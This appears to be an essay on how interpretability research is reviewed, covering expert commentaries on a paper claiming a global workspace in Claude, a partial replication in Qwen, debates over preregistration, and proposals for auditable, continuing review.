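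The commentaries appear in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of the commentators, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the version of the theory that inspired the work. They call the finding a landmark, but their first draft noted that the paper had not established ignition. In people, ignition means that a stimulus near the threshold of awareness tends either to trigger strong, widespread brain activity or to fade, with little in between. To test for it in a model, they proposed showing the model an image at gradually increasing contrast to see whether the image's representation in the workspace switches on suddenly.

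Anthropic's team was still revising the paper, partly in response to such queries, and the commentary marks which findings came after the first draft. One added analysis used sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", with the missing word replaced by a numerical blend of two country names. As the blend changed, activations in early layers shifted gradually, but from about layer 38 they stayed close to one country and then switched sharply to the other.

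That result is striking, but the blend tests which of two strong candidates wins. The proposed test is slightly different, as it is meant to show whether a faint stimulus enters the workspace at all. The sharp switch also appears in the model's full activations, although it develops somewhat sooner in the workspace directions. Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether the competition they observed mirrors ignition in the brain.

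Researchers at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies AI consciousness, raised a more basic doubt in the same collection. In the traditional theory, a workspace connects separate specialised modules. Gurnee and colleagues did not show that Claude has such modules, and without them it is less clear what "global" broadcasting means. The Eleos researchers accept that some representations are privileged but do not find the case for a workspace conclusive. This disagreement concerns what the construct requires, so more experiments of the same kind would not settle it.

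### What replicated in Qwen

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, commented on the method and, with two junior researchers, tested it on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They computed the lens from 25 prompts instead of 1,000 and had to write new test sets for several experiments.

| Test | Result in Qwen | Nanda's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping a concept to change what the model reports | Weak effect in the expected direction | Replicated |
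| Layers fall into distinct bands | Similar bands, less clean | Replicated |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success | Replicated |
| Multilingual and misspelled text | Success | Replicated |
| Word association | Poor scores, but relevant words ranked well above others | Replicated |
| Two-step factual recall | Swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step | The questions were probably too easy |
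| Poetry and arithmetic | Failed | Possibly experimenter error or a less capable model |

Nanda concludes that the core claims replicated, but the pattern of failures matters because Claude's results on multi-step recall, poetry and arithmetic were among the evidence he found most persuasive. Those results suggest that Claude stores an intermediate step and then uses it, such as "France" when asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne. If Qwen works the same way, replacing "France" in the middle layers should redirect the answer more effectively than replacing "Paris", but it did not.

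His explanations are reasonable, and a weaker model may well lack some of Claude's abilities. But nobody had said beforehand which tests Qwen had to pass. The team counted poor scores on word association as a replication after looking at examples, but did not count failures on poetry and arithmetic against the claim. A short plan could have required the team to show first that Qwen could solve the problems, and then to treat a failed swap as evidence against the method in that model.

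Nanda takes no strong position on the comparison with a global workspace. He grants that the theory seemed to make useful predictions, but warns that "it's easy to read too much into post-hoc analysis of results like this". This warning applies less to the tests Dehaene and Naccache proposed, because they described at least some of those tests before Anthropic had results.

The process resembles the first stage of a registered report because outside experts influenced the experiments while the team could still change them. Readers can see some of what the experts asked for, and they learn more from published commentaries than from an anonymous review that ends in acceptance. Nanda also did a replication, which is more than most reviewers attempt.

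However, the main results already existed when the experts saw the draft. Anthropic chose the commentators, none of whom could stop publication, and two of them had developed the theory that the paper appeared to support. Dehaene also discloses that Claude Opus 4.8 helped with the first draft of their commentary. No document specified in advance what counted as ignition or how many tests had to succeed. Dehaene and Naccache list four kinds of tests used on people and describe follow-up results for three. Readers cannot tell whether Anthropic ran the fourth, which tests whether a model detects a pattern across a whole sequence.

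A company could fix much of this without waiting for a journal. Before running the commentators' proposed tests, it could post them along with the result each theory predicts, and then publish every outcome. It could also invite at least one critic of the theory to comment.

### Exploration before confirmation

Many researchers think fixed plans suit early-stage science badly. Søgaard and colleagues present the argument as a dialogue between two invented philosophers: Socart, who is sceptical of preregistration, and Zeny, who defends it. Socart points to a 2019 study of a multilingual model, which found that knowledge transferred best between languages with similar structures. The researchers wanted to understand the model and could hardly have known in advance which differences between languages would matter. If journals reward registered studies, supervisors may steer students towards safe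 hypotheses and away from work like this.

The global workspace paper illustrates what such a policy could lose. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told Dehaene and Naccache that the team had been looking for representations the model could report, and then found that the rest of the network used them for reasoning. A plan limited to reportability would not have predicted the second finding, which is the more interesting one.

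Zeny replies that exploratory studies do not have to be registered, and that a team whose hypothesis fails can relabel its work as exploratory and report what it found. Bastian quotes the psychologist Moin Syed, who says it is simply false that preregistration prohibits exploratory analysis. A team can explore first, say so, and then register a test of whatever it found.

In Nanda's replication, the team noticed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" while reading Qwen's activations on lines of poetry. The same tokens appeared on crossword clues, puns and other ambiguous text. Steering against the directions for these tokens made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme, which suggests that they help the model identify the kind of text it is reading. Removing the directions instead had little effect. The team used only two prompts for each of three tasks, chose prompts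 on which the tokens were prominent, and searched for a separate steering strength for each prompt and direction. Nanda calls the findings preliminary, and they are a sensible basis for a registered study with new prompts and one rule for setting the steering strength.

The objection still has some force, because labels affect careers. If "exploratory" comes to mean "second-rate", researchers will avoid exploratory work or disguise it as confirmatory. Socart also notes that a researcher can search the literature for an old hypothesis that fits a new result and present it as the starting point. But interpretability has much exploration and very few registered tests, so a modest shift towards confirmation is unlikely to crowd out discovery. Registered reports make most sense for claims that others will act on, such as that a direction can be used to warn of dangerous behaviour or that a model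 has states relevant to its welfare.

### Review that continues after publication

Other researchers want review to continue for as long as people use a finding. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) begins with two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a network. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods prevented a direct comparison. Lan and colleagues agree that a free-form start was good for a new field, but argue that the field now has enough experience to begin setting standards.

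A proposed public platform would collect material that rarely becomes a paper, including failed replications, criticisms and partial results. Researchers already share much of this on forums, social media and chat servers, where others may never find it. The community would turn useful practices into guidelines that it could revise, and a tracking system would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If someone showed that a result held at only one layer, as happened with arousal in the smallest Gemma 2 model, readers could find the later claims that relied on it.

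Lan and colleagues intend this to complement peer review, and they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. The platform would also need contributors. Checking someone else's finding brings less credit than announcing a new one, so the claims that most need scrutiny might not get it.

Software could do some of the checking. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents MechEvalAgent, a system that evaluates interpretability research by running its code as well as reading the paper. On 30 research outputs, it found failures that a review of the text alone missed. But running the code cannot reveal analyses that a team tried and deleted, and neither can comments made after publication.
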